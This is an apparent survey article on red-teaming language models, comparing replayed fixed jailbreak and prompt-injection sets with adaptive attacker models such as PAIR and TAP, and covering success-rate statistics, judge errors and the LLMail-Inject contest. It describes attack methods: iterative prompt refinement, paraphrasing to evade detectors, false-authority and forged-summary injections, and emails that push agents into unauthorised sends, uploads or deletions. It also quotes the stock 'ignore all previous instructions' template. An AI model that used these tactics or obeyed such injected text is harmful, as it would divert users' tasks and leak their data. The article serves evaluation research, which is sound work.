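# Generating adversarial prompts that adapt to the target model, instead of reusing fixed attack sets

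## Attack sets, attacker models and success rates

Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults before someone else does. With language models, this mostly involves sending prompts meant to make the model misbehave and counting how often they work. Some of these prompts are jailbreaks, which a user sends to get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Others are prompt injections, instructions that an outsider hides in a web page, email or file to divert a model from its user's task. For example, a prompt injection could make an assistant forward an inbox to a stranger instead of summarising it.

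The easiest way to test a new model is to send it prompts that have worked elsewhere, without changing them. A collection of such prompts is called a fixed attack set, and using it on a model it wasn't written for is called replay. Replay is quick and gives every model the same test, but the results become less informative as developers update their models. Since about 2023, researchers have left more of the writing to a second language model, which adapts its prompts to the model under test. It is hard to say whether these adaptive attackers remain effective against newer models without first establishing what counts as a success and how many tries the attacker had.

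### The attack loop

The target model is the model or system under test. The attacker model writes the adversarial prompts. A judge, which can be a third model, a simple rule or a person, decides whether an attack succeeded. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a pipeline in which the attacker turns a harmful request into an adversarial prompt, the target responds to that prompt, and the judge compares the response with the original request and returns 1 or 0. The judge needs the original request because a disguised prompt can produce an answer that is odd but useless to the attacker.

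Suppose a bakery runs a chat assistant with a rule against recommending other bakeries. The goal of the attack, the behaviour it tries to produce, is for the assistant to name a rival. The attacker model first sends a plain question about where else in town to buy bread. The assistant redirects to the bakery's own bread, and the judge, here a script that searches each reply for the names of five competitors, returns 0. The attacker model receives that reply and sends a different prompt, perhaps a question about the history of baking on the street. If the new reply names one of the five competitors, the judge returns 1 and the loop stops. Otherwise the loop continues until the attacker has used up its query budget, the number of messages it may send to the target. When a fixed attack set is replayed, the next prompt is the same whatever the last reply was.

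The script is a poor judge. If the assistant replies that it cannot discuss the shop across the road, and gives the shop's name, the script scores a refusal as a success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work out what such mistakes do to a result. On average,

measured rate = (hit rate × true rate) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)),

where the hit rate is the share of real successes that the judge catches and the false-alarm rate is the share of failures that it wrongly flags. Take two targets that both truly fail half the time. On the first, the judge catches 90% of successes and flags 30% of failures, which gives a measured rate of 60%. On the second it catches 76% and flags 16%, which gives 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both targets, and yet one looks clearly safer. This happens in practice: the same authors cite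 a case in which two different judges often misread a safe habit of Claude 2.1 as harmful, and rarely made that mistake with other models.

### Goals and finished prompts

In the bakery example, the goal stays the same while the wording changes from message to message. Test collections can store either goals or specific wordings. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), built for the industry consortium MLCommons, keeps the two separate. It sends the target 264 seed prompts, 24 for each of eleven kinds of hazard, first unchanged and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. Across eight open-weight models, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, so the techniques added about 7.6 percentage points. Reporting only the higher figure would credit the attacks with failures that the plain requests had already produced.

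An attack goal usually stays useful longer than any one prompt written to reach it. If the bakery's developer trains the assistant to be careful with questions about local history, one prompt stops working, but the assistant still should not name a rival, so a tester can keep that goal and look for another way to reach it. Goals still need occasional checking. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of people who build AI safety benchmarks, points to hate speech, whose forms and targets change in ways that a fixed dataset cannot capture. Other goals were flawed from the start. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activities from a much larger published set. They found one clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline cases and two requests that broke no rule, so a successful attack using either of those two reveals no fault in the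 target.

### Success rates and query budgets

The usual result of a test is an attack success rate (ASR). The per-attempt ASR is the share of attempts that succeed. The per-goal ASR, often written ASR@N, is the share of goals that the attacker reaches at least once within a budget of N attempts per goal. The two can differ widely. If each attempt on a goal independently has a 2% chance of success, the attacker has about an 18% chance of reaching that goal within 10 attempts and about an 87% chance within 100 (1 − 0.98^100). The same attacker and target can therefore yield an ASR of 2%, 18% or 87%, so readers need to know the budget to tell whether a low ASR reflects a weak attack or too few attempts.

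Published comparisons have gone wrong by giving attacks different numbers of attempts. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their own method, Generation Exploitation, against 31% for GCG, an older method that optimises a string of characters added to the prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the newer method drew 392 responses for each goal and kept the best, while GCG got a single response. With 392 draws, an attack that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent the unaltered request 50 times to Llama 2 7B Chat with its randomness turned up, and succeeded on 83% of goals. The best elaborate jailbreak in an earlier study of that model had scored 88%, under a different judge. An attack that uses many attempts has to beat simple repetition before its success can be credited to its method.

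The ranking of two attack methods can depend on how many attempts each gets per goal. Feng and colleagues tested two attacks against GPT-4.1-mini, one that makes small random changes to the text and one that uses a trained attacker model. The trained attacker did better with one attempt per goal, but the random changes had overtaken it by fifteen attempts.

The 87% in the worked example assumes that attempts are independent, but real attempts are not. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan on a model released in late 2025. A single strong injection succeeded 4.7% of the time. The chance of at least one success was 33.6% in ten attempts and 63% in a hundred. If attempts were independent, a 4.7% success rate would give 38% after ten and over 99% after a hundred.

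Much of the shortfall in results like these comes from differences between goals. If 100 goals each have a 2% chance of success per attempt, a hundred attempts on each will reach about 87 of them. If four goals have a 50% chance and the other 96 are out of reach, the average is still 2%, but a hundred attempts on each will reach only four. The AI developer Anthropic reports a similar pattern in the system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report it published with the model in July 2026. In a test where the model operated a computer's graphical interface, with 14 scenarios and 200 attempts on each, 0.54% of attempts succeeded. If every scenario had had that success rate, about nine would have been broken, but all the successes were in one. In a parallel test on coding tasks, the per-attempt rate was almost the same, at 0.56%, but the successes were spread across 13 of 40 scenarios.

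Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked the arithmetic on jailbreak data for several leading models. For any single goal with a chance p per attempt, success over k attempts did follow 1 − (1 − p)^k. The average over all goals rose much more slowly, because a minority of goals had minute chances and held it down. Feng and colleagues turn this pattern into a forecast. They assume that the chances of the different goals follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, and derive

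ASR@N ≈ 1 − C × N^(−a),

where C is a constant and a is small when many goals are nearly impossible. From 100 attempts per goal they predicted the rate at 1,000 attempts to within about two percentage points on average, where a simple baseline missed by twelve. The forecast holds for one combination of attacker, target, judge and set of goals. Change any of these and someone has to fit the curve again.

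Attempts on one goal also depend on each other. A light rewording of a failed prompt will often fail for the same reason. An adaptive attacker deliberately bases each prompt on the last reply, and its chance of success may rise as it goes. The formula for independent attempts is a useful reference point for what a budget can do, but it poorly predicts what a given attacker will achieve.

### Why a fixed attack set loses value

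*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) recalls that computer security researchers kept using intrusion-detection datasets from the early 1990s for more than a decade, although the data had become obsolete within two years. Attack sets for language models also go stale, most directly because developers patch the attacks they know about. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, saw this when it used AgentDojo, a public test of prompt injection against AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) reports that an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted the existing attacks much better than its predecessor, with the strongest attack succeeding 11% of the time. Red-teamers then developed new attacks for that model on one sample of tasks and tested them on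 held-out tasks, where the best new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

A patch can also protect a model less than the score implies. In the tests by Maple and colleagues, three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers to the jailbreaks than to the same requests in plain words. The researchers do not know why, but they suggest the models may have come to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for. If so, these models would do very well on replayed attacks but could still answer harmful requests made in plain words.

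Developers may also train later models on public prompts, on purpose or by accident, and those models' scores then partly reflect memorization. MLCommons withholds its attack prompts partly for this reason. Secrecy may not be enough, though. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* suggests that a model could score better just by learning the typical format of such tests, without having seen any of the items. This is still a hypothesis, but if it is true, even a private set would become less reliable over time if its style is familiar.

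A fixed attack set saturates when nearly every target passes, and it then no longer separates them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation problems, cites a study of sixty widely used AI benchmarks in which 29 showed high or very high saturation. Anthropic has retired the Agent Red Teaming benchmark because its models had been at or near the top score for several releases. The replacement is also a fixed set, made up of 1,130 attacks chosen because they worked on many models. Within 15 attempts, these attacks succeed 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 16.5% of the time against the most robust model from another developer, so for now the new set separates models.

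A perfect score is weaker evidence when the fault is rarer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this for a set of 520 prompts. A model that fails on 0.5% of prompts is about fourteen times as likely to produce a clean result as one that fails on 1%. At a tenth of those rates, the safer model is only 1.3 times as likely to do so, which makes a clean result almost no evidence of which model is safer. A saturated set can still catch a model that has become much worse, but it is little help in deciding which of two good models is better.

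The last reason is that models gain new abilities, and each can create weaknesses that the set never tested and that more prompts of the same kind would not reveal. A collection of chat prompts from 2023 cannot test whether a model will run a malicious program, because most models at the time could not run programs. Even AgentDojo, which was designed for agents, had gaps. CAISI added tasks in which the injected instruction told the agent to run an untrusted program, send off a user's files in bulk or email phishing links to the user's contacts, and the agent frequently complied.

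### What an attacker can adapt to

An attacker model can respond only to the information in its context, which includes at least the goal. A tester can add a description of the application and its rules, which in the bakery case would cover the target's role as a shop assistant and what it is not allowed to say. The context can also include the target's replies. PAIR, an early attacker from 2023, is based on these. Other possible additions are a record of past attempts with the judge's verdicts and a library of general tactics, such as role-play, for the attacker to choose from and combine. Adaptive Instruction Composition, a more recent method, learns which combinations work.

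Giving the attacker more context makes a test harder, but not always more realistic. In Anthropic's adaptive tests, the attacker works directly on the test scenarios and gets many attempts at each. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually lack both advantages, because they do not know the deployment and repeated attempts raise the risk of detection. Detailed knowledge of the application may matter less than expected, however, since attacks that CAISI's red-teamers developed in a simulated office also worked in simulated banking, travel and messaging environments.

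An attacker can adapt within one attack, across goals or across versions of the target. An attacker that adapts only within one attack bases each message on the last reply, then starts the next goal from nothing. One that adapts across goals keeps what it has learned. If questions about local history got the bakery's assistant to name a rival, the attacker may try them early when its new goal is to get the assistant to promise a free cake. An attacker that adapts across versions keeps learning after the developer replaces the target with a newer model. A frozen attacker stops updating its weights and memory at that point. It can still respond to each reply, but what it learned earlier is about models that are no longer in use.

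This makes some progress figures hard to interpret. Anthropic's coding test uses an attacker from Gray Swan that was tuned on a previous set of models and then run against the latest ones. Its per-attempt success rate was 7.03% against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.56% against Claude Opus 5. The newer model is very likely more robust, but some of the drop could come from the attacker facing a model it wasn't tuned on. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* (2026) reports that in a public contest, attacks that beat the more robust models tended to work on the weaker ones too, but not the reverse. Old attacks therefore tend to transfer poorly to newer models, which are usually more robust.

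Attackers also differ in where their prompts come from. Some write each prompt from scratch, based on the goal and the rest of the context. Others modify an existing prompt by swapping words, rearranging sentences or moving the request into a new setting. A modified prompt starts from something that has worked before, but it may keep the features that a patch detects. A newly written prompt doesn't inherit those features, but new prompts can still be repetitive because a model without further guidance may produce the same idea many times. A program that rewrites every stored prompt in the same way for every target is not adaptive, even though the wording is new, because it uses no information about the target.

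*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches. Its system writes new prompts for each of six categories of fault, mutates them, and keeps those that either do better against the target or differ from the prompts it already has. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, it found 47 confirmed vulnerabilities, against 18 for attacks built from templates and 12 for human experts with the same query budget. Without the requirement that prompts differ from one another, the search converged on variations of a few templates.

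## Old attacks replayed on newer models

Replaying an attack on a newer model is the simplest way to find out whether it still works. Much of the early evidence comes from ChatGPT, because jailbreaks for it spread quickly online and OpenAI kept older snapshots of GPT-3.5, one of the models behind it, available alongside newer ones. Researchers could therefore send the same prompts to successive versions and compare the results.

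### Three tests on ChatGPT

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreaks that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites and in open datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. Many were variations on one another, so the researchers grouped them by similar wording and picked five from each of the 11 largest groups. They combined these 55 prompts with 390 questions that broke OpenAI's usage rules, on 13 subjects from fraud to legal advice, and sent each combination five times.

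Jailbreak attempts succeeded 68.5% of the time on the March 2023 snapshot, 67.1% on the June snapshot and 10.3% on the November snapshot (1106). On the November snapshot, 39 of the 55 prompts worked less than 10% of the time. Without a jailbreak, the model answered 41% to 42% of the questions on all three snapshots, mostly because it answered freely on subjects such as political lobbying and legal advice. Adding an old jailbreak to a question therefore made the November snapshot about a quarter as likely to answer it.

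Shen and colleagues then replaced the forbidden questions with harmless ones, such as what 1 plus 1 equals, and the November snapshot still refused. They suspected that OpenAI had added a safeguard that recognised the jailbreaks themselves. Maple and colleagues suspected something similar in three of the models they tested.

When the researchers paraphrased the jailbreaks automatically or added random typos, average success against the safeguard rose from 10.3% to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method. The average was still below the rate for plain questions. The researchers usually had to try seven to ten paraphrases of a prompt before one beat the original, so this was a small search against the new snapshot. The update also missed some less common jailbreaks. Among 129 prompts from smaller groups, average success fell from 64.4% in March to 16.2% in November, but three prompts still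 worked more than 80% of the time.

*All in How You Ask for It* (Takemoto, 2024) compares stored jailbreaks with prompts written for each snapshot, using the same 390 questions and the same three snapshots. For the stored jailbreaks, Takemoto tried 24 prompts from Shen and colleagues' collection on each question and counted the question as broken if any of them worked. In the other condition, the target model rephrased the question and a judge checked the target's answer to the new wording, for up to 25 attempts. The method is only weakly adaptive because the rephrasing step doesn't use the target's refusals, but a changed target still produces different prompts because the target writes them.

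The table sets the two studies side by side. The per-attempt rates come from Shen and colleagues and the per-goal rates from Takemoto.

| GPT-3.5 snapshot | Plain questions, per attempt | Stored jailbreaks, per attempt | Stored jailbreaks, per goal | Newly rephrased questions, per goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 77.2% | over 80% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 66.1% | over 80% |
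| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 51.3% | 81.0% |

The two November figures for stored jailbreaks, 10.3% and 51.3%, differ mainly because the second study tried 24 different prompts on each question. If each prompt had an independent 10.3% chance of success, at least one would have worked on about 93% of the questions, well above the 51.3% observed. The successes probably clustered on questions the model was more likely to answer, although the two studies also used different selections of prompts and different judges.

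Success rates differed widely between subjects. On fraud, the stored jailbreaks worked on 6.7% of questions in November, and rephrasing worked on 66.7%. On health advice, the stored jailbreaks did better, at 93.3% against 53.3% for rephrasing. Takemoto suggests that rephrasing works by removing upsetting language, and a question about managing a bowel disease has none to remove. The old jailbreaks had therefore mostly stopped working on seriously harmful requests, while many still worked on questions closer to ordinary advice.

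The method also worked better when the target model rephrased the questions itself. The success rate against GPT-3.5 was 81.0% when GPT-3.5 did the rephrasing and 65.1% when Google's Gemini-Pro did it. The rate fell by a similar amount when GPT-3.5 rephrased questions for Gemini-Pro. Prompts written by a different model still succeeded more often than the stored jailbreaks.

Every two weeks for several months, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran a range of attacks on whatever versions OpenAI was serving under the names GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (*Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, later published as *JailbreakRadar*). After the name GPT-3.5 began to point to a newer version on February 16, 2024, success declined for every attack except PAIR, in which an attacker model revises its prompt after reading the target's reply. Jailbreaks collected from the internet lost most of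 their effect, as did most attacks that disguise a request by encoding or translating it. Two other methods that search for a working prompt, TAP and GPTFuzz, remained fairly effective.

Results on GPT-4 were steadier, with only minor declines for two attacks. The name GPT-4 pointed to the same version throughout, so the test does not show how well attacks survive a GPT-4 upgrade. It does serve as a control, because the same attacks gave similar results over the same months on an unchanged version. This makes it more likely that the drop on GPT-3.5 came from the update. PAIR's steadiness is harder to interpret, because Chu and colleagues do not specify whether it wrote new prompts in each round. The result favours adaptive attacks if it did, but if they kept resending its first prompts, those prompts were unusually durable.

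### Adaptive methods with stored prompts

PAIR adapts a prompt to its target while writing it, but the finished prompt is fixed. A test that only replays saved PAIR prompts on other models is therefore not adaptive. Chu and colleagues tested both approaches, first running each method directly against each target. They then took prompts that nine of the methods had written against Vicuna, an open-weight model with few safeguards, and replayed them on seven other models.

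When PAIR worked directly against GPT-4, it succeeded on 80% of questions. The prompts it had written for Vicuna succeeded on 40% when replayed on GPT-4, barely more than the 38% for plain questions. On three generations of Meta's Llama models, the replayed prompts from all nine methods averaged 28%, lower than the rate for plain questions. These results compare models at one point in time, but they show how much less often the same method succeeds when it cannot adapt to its target.

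Some methods lost less. LAA starts from a hand-written template and searches for a string of text to add at the end. It succeeded on 74% of questions when run directly against GPT-4, and the prompts it made for Vicuna succeeded on 71% when reused on GPT-4. On Llama 3, the direct attack succeeded on 88% and the reused Vicuna prompts on 36%. Chu and colleagues think LAA's template explains why its prompts transfer well. If they are right, a prompt transfers when its general approach works on both models, and even a very effective template can fail on a model whose developer has prepared for it.

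In a broader comparison, *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied 11 attack methods, including PAIR, to 60 harmful questions and sent the resulting prompts to 12 models, four from the Llama series and eight from OpenAI's GPT series. Success rates were lower on newer models, most clearly within each family. The researchers attribute this to better safety training.

But to save money and treat the methods alike, Huang and colleagues used only Llama 2 7B Chat or GPT-4o-mini whenever a method needed a target or helper model to generate its prompts. So even PAIR's prompts appear to be stored ones for the other models in the comparison. The decline is good evidence that attacks prepared on those two models work less well on newer ones, but it doesn't show how well PAIR would work if its prompts were generated anew against each newer model.

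Some small models scored lower than large ones in this test because they could not follow the attack, not because they refused. Several of the 11 methods hide the request inside a long task, for example by splitting it into pieces that the model must reassemble. A weak model may produce something off-topic or incoherent, which the judge correctly marks as a failed attack. A more capable model can complete the task and, if its safeguards fail, answer the harmful question. A developer who replaced a small model with a larger one could therefore see the attack success rate rise even if the new model's safety training were no worse.

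The tester can check for this, much as with the sum of 1 and 1, by putting a harmless question inside the same long task. If the model answers it correctly, it can follow the attack, so its failure to answer the harmful version is more likely to be a real refusal. If it produces nonsense in both cases, the low score reflects its limited ability.

### Prompt injections from a public contest

Jailbreak collections mostly contain whatever people chose to post. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) instead gathered the prompt injections in *LLMail-Inject* by having people compete against working defences. Each contestant wrote an email that a simulated email assistant might read while summarising the user's inbox or answering a question about it. Contestants tried to make the assistant send an unrequested message with specified contents to a specified address. In the hardest version, the message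 had to include a profit forecast from another email in the inbox.

Contestants knew in general terms how the defences worked. After each try, they learned whether the assistant had retrieved their email, whether a detector had flagged it, whether the assistant had used its email tool, and whether the address and contents were right. They could not see the assistant's reply. Failed tries carried no penalty, and teams made many. Teams that eventually got past a simple text classifier needed 89 tries on average before their first success, and those that got past a language model screening the emails needed 506.

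The first phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025. The organisers then strengthened the defences, blocked close paraphrases of earlier attacks and ran a second phase in March and April. Altogether, 839 people made 461,640 attempts and produced 208,095 different prompts.

Fewer than 1% of the roughly 371,000 attempts in the first phase passed every step. Emails that a detector flagged triggered the email tool about 19% of the time, compared with 4% for those it missed. It seems contestants often had to weaken an attack to hide it.

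Abdelnabi and colleagues also ran attacks from both phases against the original defences. This reverses the usual replay, because the defence stays the same while the attacks change. Counting only attacks that had triggered the email tool, the original text classifier caught 60% of the first phase's attacks and 42% of the second's, which indicates that the later attacks were harder for it to detect. A detector that reads a model's internal activity did better on the later attacks, catching 90% of them compared with 76% of the earlier ones.

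The contest had used two target models, GPT-4o-mini and Microsoft's Phi-3. Afterwards, the researchers replayed stored attacks on four others, without adjusting the attacks to any of them:

| Model | Attacks that triggered an unauthorised email |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 47.0% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B, trained to resist prompt injection | 32.0% |
| GPT-5, with high reasoning effort | 22.8% |

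These rates are not comparable with the contest's figure of under 1%, because the replay counted any unauthorised use of the email tool, while the contest also required the email to get past a detector. The differences between models also have several possible causes. GPT-4o is larger than the contest's GPT-4o-mini but not from a later generation. GPT-5 used extra reasoning, and both GPT-5 models received the emails in a format that marked them as coming from a tool rather than the user. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore treat the comparison as descriptive.

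Still, the rates are high for a replay. On earlier tests of prompt injection, GPT-5 failed at most 0.2% of the time and Meta SecAlign less than 5%. Those tests typically use between 100 and 1,000 attacks built from fixed templates, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions. Many of the contest attacks read like ordinary office email, and people had worked hard to get them past defences. The tasks also differ, so the quality of the attacks may not explain the whole gap. But the result suggests that how quickly a fixed attack set loses its effect depends a good deal on how it was made. A varied set from determined attackers can expose faults in newer models that a set of templates misses.

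### Moving the attacks to other tasks

The researchers next tested whether the attacks depended on the email assistant setting. They kept the attack texts unchanged but had GPT-4o act as a coding agent analysing a data file that contained the emails. The agent could still send email, supposedly for alerts and test results. Although the attacks had not been written for a coding agent, they succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 58% in the original setting.

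Two further tests also changed the goal, using a language model to paraphrase successful attacks so that they asked for something else. Attacks rewritten to make GPT-4o upload a file to an outside server worked 28% of the time, and those rewritten to make it delete calendar entries worked 45% of the time. The original wording could not have achieved either goal, so the general tactic must have carried over. The difference between the two rates also shows that a single transfer test may not predict how well attacks will work on another task. All three tests used GPT-4o, the model on which the original attacks had worked best, so they do not show that the attacks can transfer to a new task and a more robust model at the same time.

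### New prompts without feedback

The same project tested prompts that were new but not adapted to their targets. GPT-5.4 read successful attacks from the contest's second phase in batches of ten. After each batch, it updated a list of techniques and instructions for writing more attacks. The final list had 12 families of techniques, including false claims of authority, social pressure and forged summaries. GPT-5.4 then used the instructions to write 500 new prompts. It received no replies from the targets and did not revise any prompt that failed.

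Of the 500 prompts, 90 (18%) triggered an unauthorised tool call on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 (2%) did so on GPT-5.2. No model could have memorised these prompts, and a filter for exact copies of known attacks would not have caught them. But they were variations on what had worked against GPT-4o-mini and Phi-3 in early 2025, and contained no information about the newer models. New wording avoids the problem that developers may already have seen the prompts in a fixed attack set, but it doesn't help the attacker find out what a particular target is vulnerable to.

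The experiment does not show how much feedback would have helped, because nobody ran an adaptive attacker with the same budget against GPT-5.4-mini or GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 might have resisted that attacker too. The researchers also did not replay the original contest attacks on these two models, so the old and new wording cannot be compared directly. Abdelnabi and colleagues present the two rates as a measure of whether the techniques can be reused, not as the highest rates an attacker could reach against either model.

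The 2% rate also doesn't mean GPT-5.2 is nearly immune. It is a rate per prompt, and ten different prompts got the model to act against its user. An attacker with feedback would know which ten worked and could write variations on them, while GPT-5.4 had no way to distinguish them from the 490 that failed.

GPT-5.4-mini failed nine times as often as GPT-5.2, although it belongs to a later generation. It is also a small model, yet attacks succeeded less often on some small models in the tests by Huang and colleagues. The kind of attack may explain the difference. A forged summary or a false claim of authority is easy to follow, so being easily confused does not protect a small model from it.

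### What else can lower a replay score

When stored attacks do worse on a newer model, better safety training is only one possible reason. Developers can also change a model or the filters around it without announcing it. Chu and colleagues saw small fluctuations on GPT-3.5 after the February update, although the version name stayed the same, and suspected further unannounced changes. Shen and colleagues could not tell whether the safeguard they encountered was part of GPT-3.5 itself or a separate filter. The difference matters to anyone who uses the model in another product, where a separate filter may be missing.

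The tester's own setup can change without anyone noticing. Many models receive the current date in a hidden part of the prompt. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) changed only this date. On Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model, switching to another plausible date undid 15% to 32% of the jailbreak successes they had reproduced. None of the eleven widely used evaluation tools they examined fixes the date by default, so a tester who replays last year's successful prompts could see some of them fail on exactly the same model. Rerunning the older model alongside the newer one, with the same date and settings, would show how much of the decline the update did not cause.

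A further problem is that attack sets usually consist of prompts that have already worked. On ordinary benchmarks, Zahran and colleagues found that a new date turned some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, so the average score barely moved. A set of only past successes has no failures that could become successes, so almost any change to the target will lower the attack success rate, whether or not the model has become safer.

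Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured a similar effect between models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They trained 75 small base models, using 25 datasets and three random starting points for each. They then gave all the models the same safety training and tested them on 3,212 jailbreak prompts. Models trained on the same data from different starting points were vulnerable to noticeably different prompts. The most effective of 91 jailbreak templates was the same for both models in only 27% of pairs. A tester who had stored only the best template for one model would often see it do worse on the other, even though the developer had done nothing differently.

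From a larger set of prompts, Chang and colleagues took the tenth that worked best on one model and tried them on a second model trained on the same data from a different starting point. They succeeded about 7% less often on the second model. That drop is far too small to explain the fall from 67.1% to 10.3% on GPT-3.5, but it could account for a small decline between two releases. The models had one billion parameters or fewer, and the effect may differ in larger ones.

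How attacks are selected can also distort comparisons between current models. Maple and colleagues tried attack settings on three models and kept the settings that worked best for their benchmark. They warn that any of the three could look less safe than other models if it later appeared in the results, and plan to exclude such models from the next version.

### Differences between judges

The ChatGPT studies report inconsistent answer rates. Shen and colleagues sent their 390 questions to the November snapshot without a jailbreak and got answers in 41.6% of attempts. Takemoto sent the same questions to the same snapshot up to 25 times each and found that 34.4% got an answer at least once. With the same model and judge, the chance of at least one success in 25 tries cannot be lower than the average chance in a single try. The most likely explanation is that the two judges counted different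 responses as answers.

Huang and colleagues show how large such disagreements can be. They had people label 330 replies to jailbreaks, leaving out obvious refusals, and ran several published judging methods on the same replies. The method from Chu and colleagues caught 99% of the real successes, but fewer than a quarter of the replies it flagged were real successes. The method from Shen and colleagues caught none of the real successes. In their own check, Chu and colleagues had found that their method matched human labels on 95% of replies. Huang and colleagues' test was harder because it left out the easy cases, counted only complete answers as successes, and ran both methods on GPT-4o-mini.

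A crude method of judging replies can reverse a conclusion. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that translate a request into a language with little training data. The average success rate was 96.0% when a script looked for refusal phrases and 2.7% when a language model graded the replies. A phrase-matching script would count a nonsensical reply in poor Zulu as a success, because the reply contains no English refusal.

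Replays over several years need to keep the same judge as well as the same prompts. Huang and colleagues found that StrongREJECT, a widely used judging method, caught about a quarter of the real successes when it ran on GPT-4o-mini and none when it ran on the more capable GPT-5.1. A tester who upgraded the judge and the target together could record a fall in successful attacks that was caused entirely by the change of judge. Regrading saved replies from earlier replays with the new judge would reveal this.

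### Exceptions to the decline

Most of the evidence for declining success comes from OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama models. Reports on other families are less consistent. *REPRO* (2026), which presents an attacker that evolves its prompts over many rounds, describes attacks found on xAI's Grok-2 that often worked on Grok-3 and Grok-4.1 with minimal changes. The researchers did not measure how often this happened, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests some weaknesses can last through several versions.

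Newer models are not always more robust to attacks that don't adapt to their target. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tests one that rewrites each request in persuasive terms and makes a single attempt without feedback. It succeeded 3.00% of the time on Claude Opus 4.8, 0.42% on Claude Fable 5 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1, the newest of the three.

An upgrade can introduce new failures even when the total number of failures falls. *JevBreak* (2026) compares two versions of a system called JEV on 981 attacks meant to push it away from an answer it would otherwise get right. The older version failed on 358 attacks and the newer one on 308. The newer version resisted 107 attacks that had worked on the older one, but failed on 57 that the older one had resisted. A tester who reran only the 358 attacks that worked on the older version would have counted 251 failures and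 missed the 57 new ones.

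## PAIR and other attackers that read the target's replies

An ordinary language model can attack another model without any special training. A tester gives it a goal, shows it how the target answered each earlier prompt, and asks for a better one. The attacker's weights, the numbers set by training, never change. Everything it learns about a target is text in its context, and is lost when someone clears that context. The attacker doesn't need retraining for a new target, which may help explain why PAIR held up better than most attacks when OpenAI updated GPT-3.5. It is less clear how much the text helps, because few studies compare the same attacker with and without it.

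### One cycle of PAIR

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, short for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement. PAIR requires only the ability to send prompts to the target and read its replies, with no access to its internals.

Suppose a tester puts a made-up password in a target's hidden instructions and tells the target to keep it secret. The attacker's context starts with the goal of getting the password, a description of the task and a few example prompts. Its first prompt is a plain request for the password, which the target refuses, and the judge gives a score of 0. The program adds the prompt, the reply and the score to the attacker's context, and the attacker writes a short assessment of what went wrong and then a revised prompt.

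If the target's reply reveals that it has a password, the attacker might next ask how many letters the password has. An answer would show that the target will discuss the password when not asked for it outright, and the third prompt can build on that. The target doesn't see this history because each prompt starts a new conversation, so the successful prompt has to work without the earlier ones.

Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these exchanges in parallel for each goal and allowed up to three prompts in each, so the target received at most 90 messages per goal. The attacker was usually Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model, and the judge was Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta. Over 100 goals, PAIR succeeded on 88% against Vicuna, 73% against Gemini Pro, 51% against GPT-3.5 and 48% against GPT-4, but only 4% against Llama 2 and at most 3% against two early Claude models. Against Vicuna,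 PAIR's successful attacks took ten messages on average, while the older method GCG used about 256,000 queries per goal and succeeded on 56% of goals.

These results do not show how much reading replies helps. On Vicuna, successes came most often on the first or second prompt of an exchange, and the attacker writes the first prompt before seeing any reply. Longer exchanges brought diminishing returns, and beyond 50 prompts the attacker tended to get stuck in a loop. Much of PAIR's success on this weakly defended target therefore came from starting many exchanges.

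Chao and colleagues also ran two ablations, tests that remove one part of a method to see what it contributes. Without the example prompts, success on Vicuna fell from 93% to 76%. Without the written self-assessment, it fell to 87%. The same attacker and target had scored 88% in the main test, so the second drop could easily be chance. The first drop is less likely to be chance, but the examples contain general advice about attacks and no information about the target.

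### Searching along several branches

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) found that PAIR's parallel exchanges often opened with nearly identical tactics, probably because every attacker started from the same context. Most of the prompts had also drifted from the goal. The paper's method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), addresses both problems. In each round, the attacker writes four variations of every surviving prompt, and a second model discards those that have drifted from the goal before the target receives them. The target answers the rest, the judge scores the answers from 1 to 10, and the ten best prompts go on to the next round, for at most ten rounds. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes this procedure as beam search, a standard technique that keeps a fixed number of the best candidates at each step.

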